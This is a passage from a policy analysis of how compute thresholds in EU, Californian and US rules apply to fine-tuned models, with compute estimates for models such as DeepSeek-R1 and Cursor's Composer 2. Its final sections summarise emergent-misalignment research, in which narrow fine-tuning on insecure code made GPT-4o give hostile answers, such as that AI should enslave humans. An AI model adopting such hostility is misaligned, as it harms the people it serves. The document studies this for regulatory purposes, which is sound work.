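| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | No, total below M |
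| 2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes |

The first row uses the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. A modifier would have had to add at least 6.2 × 10^25 operations, or about 26 trillion tokens of full fine-tuning, to bring that model under the control. This is more than Meta used to train the model originally and almost five times the European one-third threshold for it. The limit on additional training could change the result only for open-weight models above 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because a smaller model needed more than 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations to reach 10^26. When the department issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model above 10^26.

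In its introduction explaining the rule, the department puts the minimum limit at 2 × 10^25, but the note in the control list puts it at 2.5 × 10^25. The note is binding, and its figure is exactly 25 percent of the 10^26 threshold, so the lower number is probably a mistake.

Modifiers could not easily calculate M because it depended on a combination of widely used benchmarks and on an estimate of how efficiently someone could train an equally capable model. They could instead rely on guidance from the department or any published technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could request a formal classification. The rule made M more predictable by not letting it fall when training methods improved. M could still rise as open-weight models became more capable, which would let modifiers use more compute.

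The rule was clearer than the European guidelines about successive modifications. Each unpublished version still descended from the last published one, so the most natural reading is that all training since then counted. Three companies that each added 2 × 10^25 operations and kept their versions private would have reached 6 × 10^25 together. If each had published its weights, the next company could have started from zero. Companies could therefore have kept the count low, but only by publishing every intermediate version.

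### The 25 percent line for data centres abroad

The rule's other 25 percent threshold concerned where companies could modify a controlled model. The department could authorise trusted companies, as "validated end users", to receive large numbers of advanced chips for data centres abroad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text, includes the conditions these companies had to accept.

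An authorised company could not train a 4E091 model, even in part, at a data centre outside the United States and the 18 listed countries and territories, or rent out computing power for such training to a customer based outside them. But it could fine-tune an existing 4E091 model if the fine-tuning used no more than 25 percent as many operations as the original training. It needed special permission to exceed that limit.

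This was a true relative threshold, measured against the particular model that the company was fine-tuning. It differed from the limit for models built on open weights in almost every respect:

| | Closed model built on open weights | Fine-tuning at an authorised data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of | Compute needed to match the best open-weight model | Compute of the original controlled model |
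| Minimum limit | 2.5 × 10^25 | None stated |
| Effect of exceeding it | The weights can become subject to export control | The data centre needs permission for the training |

Every 4E091 model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, so the permitted amount was always at least 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it was 2.5 × 10^26. A data centre in Brazil, for example, could have used 2.5 × 10^26 operations to fine-tune the larger model, but it could not have trained a model from scratch with 10^26. The department may have accepted this because fine-tuning requires access to a controlled model, while training from scratch would create a new one outside the listed countries.

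Only some authorised companies could have used the allowance, because the rule restricted where they could store 4E091 weights. Outside the United States and the 18 listed countries and territories, they had to use secure facilities owned or operated by companies based inside that group. An American cloud company could therefore have fine-tuned such a model at its own data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not have used its own data centre there. The Brazilian company could still have used the model through an API, which the rule did not restrict.

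The condition did not define fine-tuning or specify whether successive jobs counted together. If each job had its own 25 percent allowance, four jobs could have doubled the original model's compute. The phrase "original AI model" suggests that the percentage was always measured against the first model, but it does not settle whether the limit applied to each job or to all jobs combined. The rule's definition of operations includes any later training, which supports adding the jobs together.

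### The rule's withdrawal and legal status

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and said it would publish a formal notice later. AGORA lists the rule as defunct.

Parts of the text were still in the Code of Federal Regulations more than a year later. As of 7 August 2026, the government's online edition of the code (eCFR) still included *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, which allows companies to send 4E091 weights to approved recipients. The section's history lists no amendment after January 2025.

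The department had said it would not enforce the rule, but the exception was still in the code in August 2026 because the department must publish an amendment to remove it. In practice, neither 25 percent threshold has ever limited a company that modifies a model. A company that exports model weights still depends on the department's enforcement policy, which could change faster than the code.

### Testing and control of individual models

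Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, selects models differently. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that the order instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers can then voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the order's framework. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government can access qualifying models for up to 30 days before release.

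Under such a test, training compute does not determine whether a model qualifies, so the order doesn't need a rule for adding the compute used in modifications. A small modification could matter if it made a model much better at cyberattacks, while a very large one that only added a language might not. But a modifier cannot predict the test result from its own records, because the benchmark is secret. It is unclear when a fine-tuned version would need a new test. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

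The government has also intervened against individual models. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the measure to security fears and reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request.

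A control on a named model requires no compute threshold, but an order that names only the original model may leave unclear how much someone must modify it before the control no longer applies. Under the Diffusion Rule, a fine-tuned version of a controlled model normally remained above the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it was still controlled.

Critics object mainly to the lack of rules. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions that create uncertainty for companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but calls this system arbitrary because officials acted only after the model was public. A published compute threshold would let developers know earlier whether their model is covered, but it could miss small modifications with serious effects.

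### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Three proposals in Congress would create more formal rules. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three with a known rule on compute used to modify models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its core came from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The July text counts compute as a running total, in a clause almost identical to the one in California's law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's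 duties also depend on the developer's size.

Trahan has since revised the bill. If the new version keeps the July clause, a firm that fine-tunes another company's model could be unsure, as in California, whether the original training compute counts toward its own total. Congress could prevent this by defining "developer" in a way that specifies whose compute counts.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the requirement leaves unclear whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model that needs its own approval, and it includes no count of modification compute. Requiring approval for every fine-tuned version could leave the regulator with a very large number of applications. But if fine-tuned versions needed no approval, someone other than the developer could release a much more dangerous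 version of an approved model.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. The common outline of evaluations and blocking powers also contains no rule for modification compute. A regulator that can test any model could block a dangerous one even if it had been fine-tuned very little. But if the final bill used a compute threshold to decide which models the regulator may test, whether a modified model qualified would again depend on how the bill counted the original training.

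None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a company that modifies a model could have to follow a federal count as well as the running totals in California and New York. The Great American AI Act draft would instead have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

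## How much compute real modifications use, and which lines they cross

Ordinary fine-tuning runs in 2025 and 2026 used at most a few percent of the original model's training compute. The most likely case above the European Union's one-third line is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. Cursor built it on the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's own account implies that its training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's.

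### Fine-tuning by outside developers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on examples from its own reasoning model. One of the six was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 800,000 examples of up to 32,768 tokens each and went through them two or three times. Assuming that every example had the maximum length and that DeepSeek made three passes, the run processed

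800,000 × 32,768 × 3 ≈ 7.9 × 10^10 tokens

and used

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (7.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 0.5 percent of Meta's original training compute. The true share must be lower, because many of the examples were much shorter.

DeepSeek also used 5,000 chip-hours to create its fine-tuning data, running H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At the chip's full 16-bit speed, that comes to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, though chips usually run far below full speed when generating text. Adding the full 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP to the 8B model's count would raise its share to about 3 percent, even though DeepSeek used the same data for all six models.

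Reinforcement learning on small models can be just as cheap. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists 3,800 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, at a cost of about $4,500, for a mathematics model called DeepScaleR. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the run used no more than

3,800 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP

DeepScaleR is the result of two successive modifications to an Alibaba model. Alibaba trained that model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on about 18 trillion tokens, using about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples, adding at most 0.4 percent of Alibaba's compute, and the DeepScaleR team then added at most 2.6 percent. The European guidelines don't specify which model in a chain is the original, but that doesn't matter here because the two steps together add at most about 3 percent. Open-RS3, another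 model in the same comparison, needed only 96 hours on a slower chip, the A40, or about 0.03 percent of Alibaba's compute.

### Modifications by the original developer

DeepSeek-R1 itself is a modification of DeepSeek-V3, made by the same company. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1. With the hours for creating data, the costs are:

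| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Share of DeepSeek-V3's hours |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.3% |

The comparison uses the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives 2,048 chips and 55 days, or about 2.7 million chip-hours. It also gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion active parameters, so V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips ran at the same average speed for R1, its three stages took a total of about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 5 percent of V3's compute. Without R1-Zero, which is a separate model, the share falls to 1.7 percent.

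Epoch AI's estimate for R1's reinforcement learning, 6 × 10^23 FLOP or 20 percent of pretraining, is probably too high. To perform that many operations in 147,000 hours, the chips would have had to run about 3.5 times as fast as they did when training V3. Generating text normally uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so the real share may be below 5 percent.

Kimi K2.5 shows how large an original developer's modification can be. Moonshot trained its predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens, with 32 billion active parameters. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the company then took a checkpoint from near the end of that training and continued with another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, followed by 700 billion tokens of longer material. The two parts come to

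6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for K2

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.57 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the continuation

Moonshot's further training of K2 to make K2.5 took about 105 percent of the compute of K2's original training. Another company doing the same would have crossed the one-third line, with about three times the compute needed. But Moonshot modified its own model, so under the European Commission's approach K2 and K2.5 are versions of one model.

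Moonshot did something similar in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, the company's July model. Both have 3 trillion parameters. The additional training could not have made K3.1 Pro a new model in the EU, however much compute it took.

Original developers were already doing large continued pretraining runs in 2023, when Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. Llama 2's original training used about four times as many tokens.

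### Composer 2 and its Kimi base

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. After users found references to Kimi, Cursor's vice president for developer education, Lee Robinson, said that about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). VentureBeat reported the same split, also from Robinson. Moonshot confirmed in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor did continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" on Kimi K2.5, but it didn't say how the compute was split.

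Kimi K2.5 took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, counting both of Moonshot's pretraining stages. If that is a quarter of the total, Cursor added

3 × (5.9 × 10^24) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

and the finished model took about 2.4 × 10^25. One third of the original is 2.0 × 10^24, so Cursor's training used nine times the amount at which the Commission expects a modifier to become a provider. The total is also above 10^25, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

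Nobody outside Cursor can confirm this calculation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the stages of training but gives no total for tokens or operations. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about the successor model, lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Cursor also had a reason to emphasize its own work, because critics were accusing it of hiding someone else's contribution.

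There is also some reason to doubt the figure because it is so large. 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for ordinary training of a model with 32 billion active parameters on 92 trillion tokens, six times as much text as Moonshot used for K2. Cursor is unlikely to have trained on that much code. Much of the compute probably went into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts long programming tasks many times. Attention also takes more compute per token on long texts, and Cursor did most of its continued pretraining on sequences of 32,000 tokens and some on 256,000.

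Robinson may instead have been comparing chip-hours or money. Reinforcement learning often leaves chips partly idle, so either measure could overstate the number of operations. Cursor's chip-hours would also be difficult to convert into FLOP, because its reinforcement learning used 4-bit arithmetic for much of the forward pass and 8-bit for the corresponding part of the backward pass, and chips run at different speeds at each precision.

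Still, the estimate would have to be nine times too high for Cursor's training compute to fall below one third of the original model's. If Robinson used "base" to mean only the second of Moonshot's two pretraining stages, Cursor added about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is still 150 percent of K2.5's compute and brings the total to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's choice between two counts matters more. Kimi K2.5 is below 10^25 FLOP, so its training compute is presumably measured by the direct count, which on a literal reading leaves out the generation of attempts. In the *Divergent Paths* experiments, generation took 89 percent of the operations. If Cursor used all its compute, three times the original model's, for reinforcement learning with the same split, only 11 percent of it would count. That would equal 33 percent of the original model's compute, almost exactly on the one-third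 line. If a tenth of Cursor's compute had instead gone into continued pretraining, the result would be 60 percent. Cursor has not published how it divided its compute between the two stages, so on the literal reading the case is closer than the threefold figure suggests.

Composer 2.5 is further above the line. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the company built it from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Build Fast with AI, a company blog, reads a chart from the launch as giving 7.5 percent of the total compute to Kimi K2, 7.5 percent to Kimi K2.5 and 85 percent to Cursor. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, also gives 85 percent. The two equal shares for Kimi fit Moonshot's two pretraining runs of about 15 trillion tokens each, which suggests that the chart compares operations and that the base includes both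 stages. Cursor's part would then be 85/15, or about 5.7 times the original:

5.7 × (5.9 × 10^24) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Even on the literal direct count, with only 11 percent of this included, the share would be 62 percent.

If Cursor offers these models to customers in the EU, it is probably the provider of both, and the AI Act presumes both are systemic-risk models. Cursor could contest the presumption by arguing that its training made them narrower. The technical report supports that argument by describing Composer 2 as "specializing entirely on coding ability". But it also calls the model "frontier-level" at coding, and the Commission could reply that a model can pose a systemic risk without being good at everything.

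### The same modifications under each rule

The table shows which rules each modification would trigger. A dash means the rule applied only to original models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The last row is a hypothetical modification of a much larger model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Modification | Compute added | Share of original | EU: one third | California: running total | SB 1047: 3 × 10^25 | Federal proposal: 10^26 per run | Diffusion Rule: models built on open weights | Diffusion Rule: data centres abroad |
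|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | | | Commission guidance, in use | In force; New York's copy from January 2027 | Vetoed | Never adopted | Not enforced | Not enforced |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned by DeepSeek | up to 3.8 × 10^21 | up to 0.5% | No | No | – | No | No | – |
| DeepScaleR | up to 4.3 × 10^21 | up to 2.6% | No | No | – | No | No | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original developer) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5% | No, same model | No | – | No | No | – |
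| Kimi K2.5 (original developer) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 105% | No, same model | No | – | No | No | – |
| Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 300% | Yes | No | – | No | No | – |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 570% | Yes | No | – | No | No | – |
| Hypothetical | 4 × 10^25 | 20% | No | Disputed | Yes | No | Depends | No |

Of the rules in the table, only the EU's covers the two Composer models. Composer 2.5 added more than SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that bill counted fine-tuning only when the original model was above 10^26, and Kimi K2.5 is smaller than that. The California law and the Diffusion Rule's open-weight test both require a total of at least about 10^26, and Composer 2.5's total is 3.9 × 10^25.

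The results are almost reversed for the hypothetical modification. It uses more compute than any real one in the table, but only 20 percent of the compute used to train its very large original, so it stays below the EU's one third and the Diffusion Rule's 25 percent limit for data centres abroad. SB 1047 ignored the original's compute once that was above 10^26 operations, so the modification's 4 × 10^25 operations would have made the modifier responsible for the new model. The bill's $10 million cost test would not have prevented this, because the run would cost about $68 million at the H100 rental price of $2.49 per hour that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* gives for April 2026 and the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1.

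Whether the modification crosses California's threshold depends on whose compute counts. The total is 2.4 × 10^26 operations, but the modifier's own share is less than half the threshold. Under the per-run proposal, the modification clearly falls below the threshold, because that proposal never added the original training compute to someone else's run.

Whether the modified model needs a licence under the Diffusion Rule's open-weight test depends on the compute needed to match the best open-weight model. If that figure is 2 × 10^26, the modified model needs no licence. If it is 1.2 × 10^26, the limit on added training is 3 × 10^25, and the modified model's weights are controlled if the modifier keeps them private.

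The next table gives the amount of additional compute that would trigger each rule for the two originals.

| Rule | Kimi K2.5 (5.9 × 10^24) | Original of 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 2.0 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| California, if all compute counts | 9.4 × 10^25 | Any amount |
| California, if only own compute counts | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| SB 1047 | Never | 3 × 10^25 |
| Federal per-run proposal | 10^26 in one run | 10^26 in one run |
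| Diffusion Rule, built on open weights | At least 9.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25, if the reference figure is 2 × 10^26 |
| Diffusion Rule, data centres abroad | Never | 5 × 10^25 |

The EU's line, a third of the original model's compute, equals SB 1047's line of 3 × 10^25 FLOP when the original used 9 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 applied only to originals above 10^26 FLOP, so its compute line was stricter than the EU's for every model it covered.

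A relative threshold can also work together with a running total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the United States add fine-tuning compute to the original training compute once the fine-tuning exceeds 15 percent of the original. They wanted to close a loophole in Executive Order 14110 that might let a developer keep a model just below the threshold and then improve it by fine-tuning. Their rule would count the hypothetical modification but not DeepSeek-R1. It would also leave a small gap, because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned with 13 percent more would total 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, above the order's threshold of 10^26, but the rule would not count the fine-tuning.

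### The growing share of post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining, mainly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Few developers publish how they divide their compute, so the evidence that post-training is taking a larger share comes from a few models. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that pretraining compute was becoming a less reliable guide to a model's abilities because developers were getting more of their gains from post-training. At DeepSeek, post-training still cost only about 5 percent as much as pretraining.

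The two Composer models offer the closest comparison over time, because Cursor trained both from the same checkpoint. By Cursor's figures, the compute it added rose from about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2026 to 3.3 × 10^25 in May. But these figures include continued pretraining, and a company that specialises in improving other developers' models isn't typical of the industry.

A developer can devote a larger share of compute to post-training and still use less compute overall. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that market pressure left OpenAI too little time to scale up the new post-training methods further. Epoch AI expected total compute to rise again with GPT-6, once OpenAI had learned how to use more compute productively in post-training. The comparison covers only each model's final training run and excludes experiments.

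If outside modifiers follow the same path, more of them will cross the EU's one-third line. The increase may be limited, though, because original developers are also doing more post-training, which raises the compute against which a modification is measured. If a developer spends 100 units on pretraining and 5 on post-training, a modifier reaches the line at 35 units. If the developer instead spends 100 units on each, the line moves to about 67. A modifier that adds 40 units is a provider only in the first case. For modifiers that start from a checkpoint with no post-training, it would be fairer to measure against the pretraining compute alone, since they don't benefit from the rest.

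The cost of reaching one third gives an idea of who might be affected first. The table again uses $2.49 per chip-hour and Meta's reported speed.

| Original model | One third of its compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter model | 5.4 × 10^22 | $92,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 × 10^23 | $410,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.0 × 10^24 | $3.3 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 | $22 million |

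Reinforcement learning usually runs at lower speeds, so it would cost more in practice. Even so, a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford to cross the line on a small model. DeepScaleR would have needed at least 13 times as much compute to cross it, which is a modest increase by the standards of AI training. The next modifiers covered by the EU's rule could therefore include people working on small models, who would have the lighter duties of an ordinary general-purpose model, as well as companies like Cursor.

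The effect would differ under the American rules. When a developer moves compute from pretraining to post-training, California's running total stays the same, but a per-run count could fall because the largest single run becomes smaller. At the same price, 10^26 operations would cost an outside modifier about $170 million, so the narrower reading of California's law would affect very few outside modifiers.

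A company that can use that much compute may prefer to train its own model instead of modifying someone else's. Cursor is already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the total is about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU's one-third rule would not apply because the new model isn't a modification of an existing one, but Cursor would be its provider from the start. In California, Cursor would be a frontier developer if it uses at least 10^26 of those operations itself.

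## Whether compute predicts how much a modification changes a model

Every compute threshold for modifications is based on the assumption that more compute means more change. This is roughly true of a model's general ability, but much less true of its skill in one field or its behaviour, such as the advice it gives a patient, because these depend heavily on what the new training data contains.

### The case for compute

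The main evidence for compute thresholds comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls in a regular way as training compute grows. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, describes how supporters of thresholds use this pattern to argue for regulation. These supporters reason that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it and will have more people using and relying on it.

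Compute is also known before training starts, whereas a behavioural test requires a trained model. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson describes the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models as straightforward and fairly easy for companies to assess. The one-third rule is that easy to apply only if the modifier knows the original model's compute. Compute is harder for outsiders to assess, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to detect developers who get around a threshold by fine-tuning.

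Small firms gain the most from a clear numerical threshold. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, so nearly all of these modifiers could show with a short calculation that they were below the one-third threshold, whereas a behavioural test would require each of them to measure how their model behaves.

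Meyers and colleagues object that companies and regulators will focus on the calculation instead of the risk, and that some companies will adjust their training to stay below the threshold. They expect the 10^25 threshold to matter less over time, because so few companies make systemic-risk models that the AI Office can assess each one. But they argue that numerical thresholds remain useful in EU merger control because there are so many mergers. The same reasoning supports a threshold for modifiers, because there are tens of thousands of modified models and a regulator needs a quick way to choose which ones to examine, even one that predicts change poorly.

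### Where the 14.4 percent figure comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos tried to derive a threshold from data. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, so they looked for the smallest increase in compute that would produce a detectable gain in general ability. They used the scaling law from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes. The calculation has three steps:

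1. The loss in the Chinchilla data has a standard deviation of about 1 percent.
2. To be 95 percent certain that a model has improved, its loss therefore has to fall by about 2 percent.
3. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15, the required compute is 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original amount, an increase of 14.4 percent.

The proposal rounds this figure up to a threshold of 15 percent to avoid false positives. It would also add up successive fine-tuning runs, so eight runs of 2 percent each would exceed the threshold with a total of 16 percent. By the same formula, one third more compute lowers the loss by about 4 percent, and 2 percent more compute lowers it by 0.3 percent.

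The 14.4 percent figure therefore doesn't come from measurements of fine-tuned models. Pistillo and Villalobos do show test scores for three fine-tuned model families from 2021 and 2022, but only as an illustration. Bloomz and Flan were fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Minerva to do mathematics. All three used less than 10 percent of the original compute, so a 15 percent threshold would have missed them. Yet Pistillo and Villalobos present them as evidence that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's capabilities, particularly on narrow tasks.

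Pistillo and Villalobos also apply an exponent of about 0.15 to the whole loss, but in the Chinchilla formula it describes only the part above a floor of 1.69, which no amount of training removes. For the Chinchilla model itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94, so only 0.25 is above the floor. Lowering the total loss by 2 percent without making the model larger would take about 160 percent more training data. One third more data would lower the loss by only about 0.7 percent, which is within the noise. If this is right, neither 15 percent nor one third is the point at which a general improvement becomes detectable.

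Even a correct figure would apply only to further training on general text, because that is what the scaling law describes. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge an exception, a method called UL2R, which continues training with a different mix of prediction exercises and can drastically improve a model's performance with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute.

### Small runs with large effects

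In the clearest counterexample, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) changed the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). According to Nature Asia's summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers, including some saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to coding, compared with 0 percent for the original. The researchers had selected these questions, so 20 percent is not the rate in ordinary use.

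The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and they also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through them used 6 million tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, so the fine-tuning used at most about one three-millionth of the original compute. The fine-tuning would have needed a million times as much data to reach the European threshold.

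The control experiments are even stronger evidence against compute as a predictor. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational examples had the same code as the harmful ones and differed only in the request. Only the harmful examples made the model hostile, but the two runs used nearly the same compute, so no compute threshold could distinguish them. Betley and colleagues conclude that researchers still need a science that can predict when and why an intervention misaligns a model.

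A narrow change can also matter. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0 percent of test cases before fine-tuning and 10.8 percent afterwards. The researchers traced part of the change to one layer of the network, and intervening there raised the rate to 22.6 percent. They did not test versions from partway through the fine-tuning, so they don't know how much training it took to change the behaviour. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the modifier does not intend it.

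Specialised skills can also improve quickly. The small model that Erben and colleagues cite became much better at school mathematics after fine-tuning with about 2 percent of the compute used to train it originally. The formula behind the 14.4 percent figure predicts that this much extra training lowers the loss by only 0.3 percent. Both can be true because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and mathematics is a small part of that text.

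### General ability and ability in one domain

One explanation for these results is that fine-tuning mostly works with abilities the model already has. Pistillo and Villalobos cite several studies in which fine-tuning strengthened or redirected existing abilities without creating new ones. A model pretrained on a large amount of mathematics may need only a few examples to use it well. Teaching the model a language that barely appeared in its pretraining data would take far more data, and therefore more compute.

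Adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, according to *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The same amount of compute could therefore ruin an ability or barely improve it.

The Commission's test looks at changes in a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute is a reasonable guide to changes in generality, because a modifier with little compute is unlikely to make a weak model broadly strong unless it can train on the output of a much stronger one. Compute is a worse guide to changes in capabilities in a single field, and worse still for systemic risk, which can depend on one dangerous skill or on how the model behaves.

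Original models can also have advanced specialised abilities despite relatively little training compute. ESM3's developers trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European systemic-risk threshold, but its protein-design abilities were state of the art. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could therefore designate it as a systemic-risk model. The Commission has no equivalent power to designate a modifier as a provider, although its case-by-case assessment gives it some room to do so.

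### Measuring the change directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models, in one of two ways.

The first uses capability profiles. Evaluators give both models tasks of known difficulty and estimate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains. They then add up the differences:

d = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + |A₃ − B₃| + |A₄ − B₄|

where A is the original model's level in each domain and B is the modified model's. If the original scores 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 and 3.5 and the modified model scores 3.0, 3.4, 2.8 and 4.0, the distance is 0.7.

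Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure partly because successive changes in the same direction add up. If three companies each move a model by 0.3 in the same direction, the last version is 0.9 from the first, while changes in opposite directions cancel out. Regulators who measured from the first model could catch a chain of small modifications, which the one-third rule may miss.

The second method compares answers to individual questions. Two models can have the same overall score but make different mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

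κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities that both models assign to each possible answer. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If both models give the correct answer an average probability of 80 percent on questions with four options, expected agreement is about 65 percent. An observed agreement of 90 percent would then give a κ of about 0.71. A κ of 1 means that the models always make the same choice, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance.

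Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. But a capability profile could miss emergent misalignment, because a model can become hostile while remaining just as good at reasoning and coding. They suggest adding a profile of a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, but leave the details to future work. Comparing individual answers could reveal a change in behaviour, but only if the evaluators chose the right questions. A general knowledge test probably wouldn't show that a model had stopped recommending urgent care.

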